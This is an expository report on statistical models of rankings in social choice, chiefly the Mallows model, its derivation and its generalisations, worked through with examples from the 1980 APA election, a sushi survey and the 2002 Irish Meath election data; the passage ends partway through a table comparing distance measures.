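# Statistical models of rankings in social choice: Mallows, Plackett–Luce and riffled independence

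## What does a model of rankings have to describe?

A statistical model of rankings assigns a probability to every order, from best to worst, in which a person might rank a set of things, such as candidates on a ballot, kinds of food or products in a shop. These models are studied in statistics, in social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision) and in the part of machine learning concerned with people's preferences.

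Researchers use models of rankings for two purposes. The first is to learn from real ballots which alternatives are popular, how far the voters agree, whether they split into camps, and what the next ballot will probably look like. The second is to generate artificial ballots. Measuring how often a voting rule picks a poor winner requires thousands of elections whose conditions the researcher can vary at will, and real elections don't provide these. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, compared four voting rules on artificial votes. They represented voters and candidates as points in a space, derived each voter's ranking from those positions, and measured how well each rule picked out the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

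A statistical culture is any random procedure for producing artificial votes. A model may be good at producing artificial votes but bad at describing real ones, or the reverse. An experimenter wants a model that is quick to sample from and has one or two parameters with clear meanings, and may not care whether the votes match any particular election. The best-known family is the Mallows model, which makes a ranking less probable the further it is from one central ranking. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) examines a problem that arises when the number of alternatives changes.

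### Rankings and the distance between them

This report calls the things being ranked alternatives and writes m for the number of them. A ranking orders all m alternatives, without ties. A profile is a collection of n rankings of the same alternatives, one per voter. Many papers instead use n for the number of alternatives, so their formulas need converting.

The usual measure of how much two rankings differ is the swap distance, which most of the literature calls the Kendall tau distance. It is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in different orders. For example, A B C and B C A both put B before C, but they order A and B differently, and also A and C, so their distance is 2. Starting from A B C, two rankings lie at distance 1 (B A C and A C B), two at distance 2 (B C A and C A B), and only the full reversal, C B A, at distance 3. With m alternatives the largest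 possible distance is m(m − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten alternatives. The swap distance also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring alternatives that turns one ranking into the other.

The simplest model, impartial culture, ignores distance and gives every ranking the same probability, 1/m!. Each voter draws a ranking independently of the others, so no alternative is more popular than any other and voters agree only by chance. Marden's (2017) *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* treats this uniform model as the benchmark to reject before looking for structure in the votes.

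### More rankings than voters

The saturated model, at the opposite extreme from impartial culture, gives each ranking a separate probability. With m alternatives there are m! rankings, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the model has m! − 1 free parameters. This is manageable for five alternatives, which have 120 rankings, but ten alternatives have 3,628,800 and twelve have about 479 million.

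The full list of probabilities is hard to store. At eight bytes per probability, the list for twelve alternatives takes about 3.8 gigabytes and the list for fourteen nearly 700. *Uncovering the Riffled Independence Structure of Rankings* (Huang and Guestrin, 2010) gives roughly 14 gigabytes for twelve, which is too high, though the growth is as steep as the paper suggests. The list is also hard to compute with, because finding the probability that a voter prefers A to B requires adding up half of its entries.

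Bigger computers ease both of these problems, but not the shortage of votes. A survey that asks 5,000 people to rank ten alternatives can observe at most about one in 726 of the possible rankings. A saturated model would give each observed ranking its share of the votes and every other ranking a probability of zero, which would rule out nearly every ranking the next respondent might give.

Huang and Guestrin argue that the assumption that voters use only a few of the possible rankings suits preferences badly, because people are often indifferent, though it is sensible for some other applications. Voters who do not care about k of the alternatives will order them more or less haphazardly, and that alone spreads probability over at least k! rankings, which is 720 when k is six.

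### Three collections of real rankings

Much of the argument about these models turns on how they fare with actual votes, and three datasets come up repeatedly.

The dataset with the fewest alternatives comes from the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association (APA), in which members ranked up to five candidates. Quantargo's *American Psychological Association Data (partial orderings)* lists 15,449 voters. Only 5,738 of the ballots are complete, and most analyses use those, including Diaconis (1989), *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data*. Members who ranked every candidate may not have held the same opinions as members who stopped after one or two.

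These ballots are very useful because voters cast every one of the 120 possible rankings. Diaconis and Eriksson (2004) print all 120 counts in *Markov Bases for Noncommutative Fourier Analysis of Ranked Data*. If every ranking were equally likely, each would receive about 48 votes. The actual counts range from 11 to 186, and the most common ballot is Kiesler, Bevan, Iscoe, Wright, Siegle.

That ballot appears in the printed data as 23154. The digits give the ranks of candidates 1 to 5 in order, so candidate 1 came second, candidate 2 third and candidate 3 first. Diaconis and Eriksson describe the digits as a list of candidates from first to last. Under that reading candidate 3 would have only 1,313 first places, but their own summary reports 28.0%, or 1,609. The two conventions are easy to confuse, and Marden distinguishes them at the outset.

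A common way to condense a profile is the position table, an m by m table of how often each alternative takes each rank. (The literature calls its entries first-order marginals.) Huang and Guestrin give this one for the complete APA ballots:

| Rank | Bevan (1) | Iscoe (2) | Kiesler (3) | Siegle (4) | Wright (5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1,053 | 775 | 1,609 | 1,172 | 1,129 |
| Second | 1,519 | 1,077 | 960 | 972 | 1,210 |
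| Third | 1,313 | 1,415 | 793 | 1,089 | 1,128 |
| Fourth | 1,002 | 1,416 | 1,050 | 1,164 | 1,106 |
| Fifth | 851 | 1,055 | 1,326 | 1,341 | 1,165 |

Charles Kiesler has by far the most first places, 1,609. He also has 1,326 last places, only 15 fewer than Max Siegle, who has the most. William Bevan has many second and third places and the fewest last places. The winner therefore depends on the voting rule. Diaconis and Eriksson report that Kiesler wins under plurality, which counts only first places, and under the Hare system, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Bevan wins under Borda's rule, which amounts to choosing the best average rank (2.84 for Bevan, 2.92 for Kiesler), and under Coombs's rule, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places.

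The votes reflected a quarrel between academic and clinical psychologists. Bevan and Kiesler were research psychologists, Siegle and Logan Wright were clinicians, and Ira Iscoe was a community psychologist. The full counts show the split. Bevan and Kiesler fill the top two places, in either order, on 1,233 ballots, and Siegle and Wright on 834, compared with about 574 for each pair under impartial culture.

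The position table treats each candidate separately, so nobody could recover those two numbers from it. Suppose a third of voters rank the candidates A B C, a third B C A and a third C A B. Each candidate then comes first, second and third equally often, and two thirds of the voters prefer A to B. Now suppose instead that the voters divide equally among A C B, B A C and C B A. The position table is the same, but two thirds of the voters prefer B to A. A position table is a good summary and a useful check on a model, but a model that reproduces it may still be wrong about which of two candidates would beat the other.

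The second dataset is a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima, who asked 5,000 people to rank ten kinds of sushi: shrimp, sea eel, tuna, squid, sea urchin, salmon roe, egg, fatty tuna, tuna roll and cucumber roll. The answers are available as *Sushi Data (00014)* in PrefLib, an online library of preference data. Here too, some alternatives divide opinion. Many respondents rank sea urchin near the top, and many others rank it near the bottom. A model that gives each alternative one typical rank, with some scatter around it, will fit the ranks of both sea urchin and Kiesler poorly.

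The third dataset comes from the Meath constituency in Ireland's 2002 parliamentary election, where 14 candidates stood for five seats. Ireland uses the single transferable vote, in which voters rank as many candidates as they please. Meath was one of three constituencies that voted electronically that year, and Huang and Guestrin use a subset of roughly 2,500 ballots that rank all 14 candidates. But 14 candidates can be ranked in about 87 billion ways. The two main parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, had three candidates each, so it is natural to expect some candidates to rise and fall together. The Sinn Féin candidate had one of the two lowest average ranks, yet a significant part of the electorate ranked him very high.

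### Scoring a model against votes

The standard score for comparing how well models describe a profile is the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole observed profile. If voters fill in their ballots independently, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the n rankings. Such products are tiny, so people work with the logarithm, which is the sum of the rankings' log-probabilities. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values that make this sum as large as possible.

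A closely related quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. Write p(r) for the share of voters who cast ranking r and q(r) for the probability that the model gives it. The divergence is

D(p, q) = Σ p(r) × log( p(r) / q(r) ),

where the sum runs over all rankings with p(r) above zero. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the model gives probability zero to a ranking that somebody actually cast, the divergence is infinite.

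Impartial culture assigns each APA ballot a probability of 1/120, whose natural logarithm is −4.79. The saturated model, which fits as well as any model can, has an average log-likelihood of −4.64 per ballot on the published counts. The difference, about 0.15, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of impartial culture from the votes. For any model, the divergence is the gap between its average log-likelihood and that of the saturated model, so the parameters that maximise the likelihood also minimise the divergence. A divergence of 0.15 is not large, because the APA's members were spread widely over the possible rankings, but with 5,738 ballots it is far more than chance would produce under impartial culture.

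A high likelihood on the ballots used for fitting is weak evidence for a model by itself, since extra parameters can only raise it. A better test is to fit the model to some of the ballots and score it on others.

### Why ranks are not independent

When a distribution over many variables is too large to write down, the usual remedy is to find groups of variables that are independent of one another and describe each group separately. For example, if the ranks of five kinds of sushi were independent of the ranks of the other five, two lists of 5! = 120 probabilities each would replace one list of 10! ≈ 3.6 million.

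Two alternatives cannot share a rank. Kiesler came first on 28.0% of the complete APA ballots and Bevan on 18.4%. If their ranks were independent, both would come first on 5.1% of ballots, or about 295, but no ballot can rank both first. The same contradiction arises whenever two alternatives each have some chance of taking the same rank. This includes impartial culture, where learning that A came first lowers B's chance of coming first from 1/m to zero.

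The ranks of two alternatives can be independent only if no rank is open to both. For groups, Huang and Guestrin state that if the ranks of one group are independent of the ranks of the rest, that group occupies a fixed set of ranks with certainty. In their example of two vegetables and four fruits, independence might mean that the vegetables always take the top two places and the fruits always take the other four. This restriction is almost never reasonable for voters. It can be reasonable in sports tracking, where a permutation matches players to positions on a field, because a camera may confuse two players in red without confusing a player in red with one in blue.

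They also looked for the distribution closest to the APA ballots in which Kiesler's rank is independent of the ranks of the other four candidates. The best one puts him first with certainty, so only 24 rankings have nonzero probability. The other 96 have zero probability, but 4,129 people cast one of those 96, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

One remaining option is to use a formula with few parameters, as the Mallows model does. The Plackett–Luce model also does this, filling the ranks from the top by repeatedly choosing among the items left. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) lists both among the families that researchers have built because most datasets are far too small to estimate every ranking's probability. The other option is to use a weaker form of independence that rankings can satisfy. Huang and Guestrin divide the items into two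 groups, let the order within one be independent of the order within the other, and describe separately how the groups interleave.

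## How does the Mallows model work?

The Mallows model describes a distribution over all m! rankings with two parameters, a central order and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. A ranking's probability depends only on its swap distance from the central order, and each extra unit of distance multiplies that probability by φ. If c is the central order and d(r, c) is the swap distance between c and a ranking r, then

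P(r) = φ^d(r, c) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all m! rankings, but it equals a short product:

Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × ⋯ × (1 + φ + ⋯ + φ^(m−1)).

Sums of this kind come up repeatedly, so we write S(k) for 1 + φ + ⋯ + φ^(k−1). Then S(1) = 1, S(2) = 1 + φ, and Z = S(1) × S(2) × ⋯ × S(m).

At φ = 0 every voter reports the central order, and at φ = 1 the model becomes impartial culture. Between these extremes, the central order is the most probable ranking and its reversal the least probable. Values above 1 give no new models because reversing the rankings replaces φ by 1/φ, as Bhatnagar and Peled (2013) point out in *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation*. For example, the model with φ = 2 around A B C is the same as the model with φ = 0.5 around C B A.

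Many papers write the same model in exponential form, with P(r) proportional to e^(−θ d(r, c)) and θ = −ln φ. This reverses the scale, so θ = 0 gives impartial culture and a large θ means strong agreement. Papers don't use the letters consistently. Meilă, in *(Bayesian) Statistics with Rankings*, uses θ for the exponent, whereas *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* uses θ for the φ of the formula above, and *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses φ for the exponent. Confusing the two forms changes the model, because an exponent of 0.5 corresponds to φ = 0.61. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check what a parameter value of zero means, which is complete agreement in the formula above and no agreement in the exponential form.

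### Three alternatives worked out

Take the central order A B C and φ = 0.5. The product formula gives Z = 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities:

| Ranking | Swap distance | Weight (0.5^distance) | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A B C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| A C B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B A C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| B C A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C A B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
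| C B A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The weights add up to 2.625, so the probabilities are 8/21, 4/21, 4/21, 2/21, 2/21 and 1/21. *MallowsPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with preference data, works through the same case and gets the same values.

The formula for Z works here because (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) = 1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³, and the coefficients 1, 2, 2 and 1 are the numbers of rankings at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3.

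Even in this small example most voters don't report the central order, although it is twice as probable as any other ranking. A C B and B A C have the same probability, so swapping the bottom two places of the central order lowers the probability exactly as much as swapping the top two.

### Mallows's derivation from pairwise comparisons

The English statistician Colin Mallows arrived at this formula in 1957 by considering how a judge might build a ranking by comparing items two at a time. He started from a general family of models proposed by Babington Smith in 1950, as Joe and Verducci recount in *On the Babington Smith Class of Models for Rankings* (1993).

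In Babington Smith's model, a judge compares every pair of alternatives independently, and each pair has its own probability that the judge prefers the first to the second. If the results form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge discards all the results and starts again.

With m alternatives this takes m(m − 1)/2 probabilities, or 45 for ten alternatives, and they need not be consistent with each other. Marden gives the example of a judge who prefers the first object to the second with probability 0.9 and the second to the third with probability 0.95, but the first to the third with probability only 0.1. He calls this odd but legitimate. The normalising constant is also hard to compute, because it is a sum of m! products, each with m(m − 1)/2 factors. Joe and Verducci note that people thought the full family was computationally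 intractable, and that Mallows studied several simpler cases. In one, each alternative has a strength, and its probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two alternatives' strengths. The simplest case, now called the Mallows model, assumes a central order and gives the judge the same probability p, below one half, of reversing any pair in that order.

The formula follows in a few lines, which Lu and Boutilier (2014) set out in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*. Let N = m(m − 1)/2 be the number of pairs. To produce a ranking at distance d from the central order, the judge must get exactly d pairs wrong and the other N − d right. The comparisons are independent, so the probability of this is

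p^d × (1 − p)^(N−d) = (1 − p)^N × (p / (1 − p))^d.

Discarding the cyclic results means dividing each ranking's probability by the total probability of all consistent results. The factor (1 − p)^N cancels because it is the same for every ranking, so each ranking's probability is proportional to φ^d, where φ = p/(1 − p).

In the example above, φ = 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of one third. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. All three comparisons are correct with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. The cycles have probabilities 4/27 and 2/27, so the result is consistent with probability 21/27. Given a consistent result, the probability of the central order is 8/27 divided by 21/27, or 8/21, as before.

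The error rate is therefore φ/(1 + φ), so when φ = 1 judges order each pair at random. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* describes the dispersion parameter φ as the probability of an inversion, but that would mean judges reverse every pair when φ = 1.

Marden also warns against confusing the probability in a single comparison with the probability in the finished ranking. The judge in the example prefers A to C with probability 2/3 in a single comparison, but ranks A above C with probability 16/21, or 0.76, because discarding cycles more often removes a result in which C beats A than one in which A beats C. The two probabilities agree for A and B, as they do for any two neighbours in the central order. Exchanging two such neighbours in a ranking changes its swap distance from the central order by exactly 1, so the rankings form pairs in which one member is φ times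 as probable as the other. The neighbour that is higher in the central order is therefore ranked above the other with probability 1/(1 + φ).

The derivation assumes that a judge confuses the best and worst alternatives as often as the best two, which would be unusual, though discarding sets of judgments that contain cycles partly corrects this. The word "error" also fits some rankings better than others. Lu and Boutilier distinguish cases where people imperfectly perceive a correct ranking, such as the relevance of web pages to a medical query, from cases where they simply have different tastes, such as the choice of a restaurant. The formula can describe either, but when people differ in taste nobody is making a mistake, so the derivation gives much less reason to expect the formula to hold.

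### Building a ranking by insertion

Repeating Mallows's comparisons until they are consistent also generates a ranking, but very slowly. The chance that a full set of comparisons is consistent is Z/(1 + φ)^N. For ten alternatives, that is about one in 284,000 when φ = 0.5 and about one in 9.7 million when φ = 1. A computer can stop an attempt at the first cycle, but nearly all of its work is still wasted.

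Repeated insertion avoids the waste by adding one alternative at a time to a ranking that is always consistent. Bhatnagar and Peled find a version of it in Mallows's paper and explain it as putting folders into a drawer one by one, each at a random position. The form most people now use comes from Doignon and colleagues (2004), who introduced it to study approval voting, according to Lu and Boutilier.

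Number the alternatives 1 to m in the central order. The procedure is:

1. Start with alternative 1 on its own.
2. Put alternative 2 below it with probability 1/(1 + φ), or above it with probability φ/(1 + φ).
3. Continue down the central order. Alternative i goes into rank j of the partial ranking, where j is between 1 and i, with probability φ^(i−j)/S(i), and everything from that rank down moves one place lower.

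Each new item is most likely to go in the bottom place, because the central order ranks it below every item already placed. Each place further up is φ times as probable as the one beneath it.

Lu and Boutilier illustrate the procedure with the central order a b c d and the insertion ranks 1, 1, 2, 3. The ranking starts with a alone. Inserting b at rank 1 gives b a, inserting c at rank 2 gives b c a, and inserting d at rank 3 gives b c d a. With φ = 0.5, the insertions of b, c and d have probabilities 0.333, 0.286 and 0.267, whose product is 0.0254. The Mallows formula gives the same value. The ranking b c d a is three swaps from the central order, and Z is 4.92 for four alternatives, so the probability is 0.5³/4.92 = 0.0254.

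The proof that this always works has three parts. First, each ranking comes from exactly one sequence of insertions, because removing the alternatives in reverse order and noting each one's rank as it is removed recovers that sequence. Second, when alternative i enters at rank j, it jumps ahead of i − j alternatives that the central order puts above it. Each jump creates one disagreement with the central order, and later insertions never change the relative order of alternatives already placed, so the total number of jumps is the swap distance. Third, multiplying the insertion probabilities gives φ raised to the total number of jumps, divided by S(1) × S(2) × ⋯ × S(m), so each ranking has a probability proportional to φ^d(r, c).

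This argument also proves the formula for Z. The insertion probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so the probabilities of all the finished rankings also add up to 1, and the denominator must be the normalising constant. The swap distance is a sum of m independent numbers of jumps, so for ten alternatives the sum over 3,628,800 rankings becomes a product of ten small factors. For φ = 0.5 that product is about 296, so the central order has a probability of only 0.34%.

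With the swap distance, the Mallows model has an explicit normalizing constant and an exact sampler. *Mallows permutation models with L¹ and L² distances I* (2021) contrasts this with distances based on how many places each alternative moves, which have no comparable formula.

Insertion is fast because most new alternatives stay near the bottom. A program can place alternative i by starting at the last rank and repeatedly tossing a suitably biased coin to decide whether to stop or move up one place. Lu and Boutilier show that for a fixed φ below 1, the expected number of tosses grows only in proportion to m. Each alternative needs fewer than 1/(1 − φ) tosses on average, which is two for φ = 0.5 and ten for φ = 0.9. A whole ranking of ten alternatives at φ = 0.5 takes about 17 tosses. The total grows with the square of m only as φ approaches 1. The method is still in ordinary use. For example,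 *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) generates its artificial rankings with repeated insertion or variants of it.

### Where each alternative lands

The product form of Z makes several probabilities easy to find. Suppose the top alternative of the central order takes rank k. It then has k − 1 alternatives wrongly above it, which contributes a factor φ^(k−1), and the other m − 1 alternatives can have any order among themselves. Their weights add up to S(1) × ⋯ × S(m−1), and dividing by Z leaves

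P(top alternative takes rank k) = φ^(k−1) / S(m).

The top alternative's chances thus fall by a factor φ from each rank to the next. The same argument shows that the alternative in place k of the central order comes first with probability φ^(k−1)/S(m), the same as the top alternative's probability of finishing in place k. Adding the top alternative's probabilities for ranks 1 to k gives its chance of finishing among the first k, which is S(k)/S(m).

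The position table for the three-alternative example, in twenty-firsts, is:

| Rank | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 12 |

With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, the top alternative in the central ranking comes first on half of the ballots and has an average rank of 1.99. At φ = 0.9, it comes first on 15% and has an average rank of 4.65. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* gives the general formula for this average with m alternatives, 1/(1 − φ) − mφ^m/(1 − φ^m).

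These results can be tested on real ballots. The candidate who heads the central order should have counts that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. None of the five candidates in the APA election fits this pattern. Kiesler's counts fall from first place to third but then rise again. Wright comes nearest, because his counts are almost equal across the five ranks. His counts would fit a φ close to 1, but that φ would also make the other candidates' counts nearly equal, and they are far from equal.

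Voters often choose from only part of the full list, for instance when some products are out of stock. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* proves that, for any k alternatives, the one ranked highest in the central order is also the voter's favourite among them with probability at least 1/S(k). For φ below 1, this bound is greater than 1 − φ for every k.

### How often one alternative beats another

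The chance that one alternative ranks above another depends only on φ and the gap between their places in the central order. This is because stopping repeated insertion after k steps leaves a Mallows ranking of the first k alternatives with the same φ, so later alternatives don't affect how earlier ones compare. Building the ranking from the bottom of the central order upwards shows that alternatives above a pair don't affect how the pair compares either. *Classical patterns in Mallows permutations* (2024) relies on the result that the relative order of any consecutive block of the central order follows a Mallows model with the same φ.

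In the three-alternative example, the ratio is 0.5 only for alternatives that are consecutive in the central order. Dropping B leaves A above C on 16 of 21 ballots and C above A on 5. That ratio is about 0.31, so ballots reverse A and C less often than they reverse two neighbours.

To find the probability for a gap of g, take the block of g + 1 alternatives that begins with the higher of the two and ends with the lower. Before the lower one enters, the higher one has rank a among the g alternatives present with probability φ^(a−1)/S(g). The newcomer lands above it by taking any of the ranks 1 to a, which has probability φ^(g+1−a) × S(a)/S(g+1). Multiplying these two probabilities and adding over all values of a gives the chance of an upset:

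P(lower beats higher) = φ^g × (S(1) + S(2) + ⋯ + S(g)) / (S(g) × S(g+1)).

Subtracting from 1 gives the formula that *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) credits to Mallows:

P(higher beats lower) = (1 + 2φ + 3φ² + ⋯ + gφ^(g−1)) / (S(g) × S(g+1)).

For neighbours this is 1/(1 + φ). For a gap of two and φ = 0.5 it is 2/2.625, which is the 0.76 found earlier for A against C. Other values are:

| Gap in the central order | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
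|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 0.992 | 0.661 |

Some papers write the formula as h(g+1) − h(g), where h(k) = k/(1 − φ^k). This equals the ratio of sums for φ below 1, but it divides by zero at φ = 1, where the ratio of sums correctly gives one half.

Neighbours in the central order have the smallest expected majority of any pair, 1/(1 + φ). In *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014) use this lower bound to design a procedure that finds the top alternative by asking people about one pair at a time. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of questions in their guarantee is proportional to m/ρ², where ρ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes 1/ρ² about 40 times larger. As φ approaches 1, the smallest expected majority approaches 1/2, and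 *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* notes that the central order then becomes impossible to identify.

### The expected distance from the central order

Since the swap distance is the total number of jumps in repeated insertion, its expected value is the sum of the expected jumps. Alternative i makes φ/(1 − φ) − iφ^i/(1 − φ^i) jumps on average, and adding over all m alternatives gives, for φ below 1,

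expected swap distance = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m. For three alternatives and φ = 0.5 this is 19/21, or 0.90, against 1.5 under impartial culture. For ten alternatives it is 7.3 at φ = 0.5 and 19.2 at φ = 0.9, against 22.5 under impartial culture. A φ of 0.9 is therefore much closer to complete disorder than a φ of 0.5 is, but φ = 0.5 is not halfway between order and disorder. How these values depend on m causes trouble when experimenters change the number of alternatives and keep φ fixed.

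Another way to compute the distance is to count, for each alternative, how many others the ranking places above it but the central order places below it, and then add the counts. In Meilă's example, the central order is b a d c and the ranking is c a b d. Two alternatives are wrongly above b, one is wrongly above a and one is wrongly above d, so the distance is 4. Under the Mallows model these counts are independent of one another, just as the jumps are, and the first count is the number of places the central order's top alternative has dropped.

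### A normal distribution for rankings?

*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* reports that people sometimes call the Mallows model the normal distribution over permutations. Both distributions have one peak and one parameter for the spread around it, and in both the probability depends only on the distance from the centre. Any ranking can be the centre, and changing it only relabels the alternatives without changing the shape of the distribution.

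A deeper resemblance to the normal distribution comes from *Spherically Symmetric Random Permutations* (2016). The result concerns random rankings that grow by one alternative at a time without end, where the probability of the ranking at every size depends only on its number of disagreements with a fixed order. The paper proves that every such process is a Mallows model or a mixture of Mallows models. The normal distribution has the same role among infinite sequences of numbers whose distribution depends only on the distance from the origin.

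The comparison with the normal distribution is poor for large deviations. The normal density, proportional to e^(−x²/2), falls exponentially with the square of the distance from the centre, whereas the Mallows probability falls exponentially with the distance itself. This makes it closer to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. A normal curve fitted to the spread of typical ballots would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of an extreme one. The positions of individual alternatives have similar tails. Bhatnagar and Peled prove that the probability that an alternative is t or more places from its central rank is at most 2φ^t and, for t up to about an eighth of m, at least half of φ^(2t−1). *The two-sided infinite extension of the Mallows model for random permutations* (2011) finds the same geometric decay in a version with infinitely many alternatives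 in both directions.

In the same 1957 paper, Mallows also introduced a ranking model much closer to the normal distribution. It replaces the swap distance with Spearman's distance, the sum of the squared differences between ranks. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) identifies this as the ordinary squared distance between two lists of numbers. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) observes that the model's likelihood resembles a multivariate normal one, apart from having finitely many possible values. Sorting the alternatives by average rank gives the best estimate of the model's central order, much as the average estimates the centre of a normal distribution. With the swap distance, the best estimate is the ranking that the Kemeny rule returns.

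Ranks also have a minimum and a maximum, unlike values drawn from a normal distribution. The top alternative in the central order can only move down and the bottom one can only move up, so the distributions of their ranks are skewed, even though the model gives the same probability to all rankings at the same distance from the central order. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.9, the top and bottom alternatives have average ranks of 4.65 and 6.35, although their positions in the central order are 1 and 10. Using average ranks to estimate these positions would badly understate the gap between them.

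Most ballots lie some distance from the central order because few rankings are close to it. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, a ranking at distance 6 is 64 times less probable than the central order, but 2,298 rankings lie at that distance. Together they account for about 12% of ballots, compared with 0.34% for the central order. Normal distributions in many dimensions also put most of their probability away from the peak, although the one-dimensional bell curve does not.

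The single spread parameter φ is more restrictive for rankings than the comparison with a normal distribution suggests. A normal distribution over several variables can give each variable its own spread, but the Mallows model applies one φ to the whole ranking, so the first and second alternatives in the central order swap exactly as often as the ninth and tenth. Voters often know which candidates they like best but have no firm opinion about the rest, and no value of φ can describe both the agreement at the top and the disorder below it.

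## What do extensions of the Mallows model add?

The most direct way to model voters who agree about the top places but not about the rest is to give the Mallows model more than one φ. Fligner and Verducci introduced such a model, now called the generalised Mallows model, in 1986 (Sørensen, Vitelli and colleagues, *Bayesian inference from rank data*, 2014). It splits the swap distance into m − 1 counts and gives each its own φ. The ordinary Mallows model is the special case in which all the φs are equal.

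### A separate spread for each step

The split can follow either the alternatives or the ranks. Take Meilă's example again, in which the central order is b a d c and a voter reports c a b d, four swaps away. The counts by alternative are 2 for b, 1 for a and 1 for d. To count by rank, go down the voter's ranking and note how many of the remaining alternatives the voter skips in the central order:

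| Voter's next choice | Central order of what remains | Alternatives skipped |
|---|---|---:|
| c | b a d c | 3 |
| a | b a d | 1 |
| b | b d | 0 |
| d | d | – |

These counts are 3, 1 and 0, which also add up to 4. With either split, the first count can be anything from 0 to 3, the second from 0 to 2 and the third 0 or 1. Every such combination belongs to exactly one ranking, as *Content Modeling Using Latent Permutations* (2014) proves for the counts by alternative, so the counts can vary independently. If S(k, φ) stands for 1 + φ + ⋯ + φ^(k−1), a ranking of four alternatives with counts s₁, s₂ and s₃ has probability

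P(r) = φ₁^s₁ / S(4, φ₁) × φ₂^s₂ / S(3, φ₂) × φ₃^s₃ / S(2, φ₃).

Suppose φ₁ = 0.1, φ₂ = 0.5 and φ₃ = 1. In the version by rank, b comes first on 90% of ballots, voters agree moderately about second place, and they order the last two alternatives at random, a pattern that no single φ could produce.

The two versions are different models, although the literature uses one name for both. With these values, c a b d has a probability of 0.00013 when the distance is split by rank and 0.0013 when it is split by alternative, because φ₁ applies to a count of 3 in one version and 2 in the other. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* splits the distance by rank. It also gives a polynomial-time recursion for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such models, even when their central orders differ, so comparing them doesn't require a sum over m! rankings.

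Neither version can match Kiesler's votes in the APA election if he heads the central order. In the version by alternative, the counts for the candidate who heads the order must still fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. In the version by rank, that candidate is the likeliest choice among those who remain, so his count at each rank must be at least the average of his counts from that rank down. Kiesler has 960 second places, which is below his average of 1,032 from second place to fifth. The version by alternative does help with Wright, whose votes are spread almost evenly. He can head the central order with a φ near 1 without the other four candidates having to share that φ.

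### Free insertion probabilities

In repeated insertion for the Mallows model, each place further from the expected one is φ times as probable as the place before it. *The Repeated Insertion Model for Rankings* (Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter, 2004) generalizes this by letting the i-th alternative enter its i possible places with any probabilities that add up to 1.

Step i has i − 1 free probabilities, so the model has 0 + 1 + ⋯ + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 parameters, besides the order of insertion. This is 6 for four alternatives and 45 for ten, compared with 3 and 9 for generalised Mallows. The model reduces to the generalised Mallows model by alternative when alternatives are inserted from the bottom of the central order upwards and the probabilities fall geometrically.

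The last alternative inserted keeps its place, so its insertion probabilities are also its probabilities of taking each rank. If Kiesler is inserted last, with probabilities of 28.0%, 16.7%, 13.8%, 18.3% and 23.1% for first to fifth place, the model exactly reproduces the share of voters who put him in each place. But it also assumes that his place is independent of how voters order the other four candidates, which is doubtful in an electorate split between academics and clinicians.

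The inversion model in *Commutative Algebra of Statistical Ranking* (2011) also has m(m − 1)/2 parameters, one for each pair of alternatives that a voter might reverse. Its normalising constant has no short formula, whereas repeated insertion needs no such constant because its probabilities already add up to 1. Sampling from repeated insertion is easy, but *Probabilistic Inference over Repeated Insertion Models* reports that inference is provably intractable in general. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the probability that a ranking respects a given partial order.

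Lu and Boutilier let each insertion depend on the earlier ones. The resulting model can represent any distribution over rankings, but without some restriction it has m! − 1 parameters, as many as the saturated model.

### Other measures of distance

The Mallows formula works with any distance between rankings, and the choice matters because it determines which rankings count as close. The table compares the central order A B C D with D A B C, which moves D from last to first, and D B C A, which swaps A and D.

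| Distance | What it counts | To D A B C | To D B C A |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Swap | Pairs in different orders | 3 | 5 |
| Footrule | Places moved, added over all alternatives | 6 | 6 |
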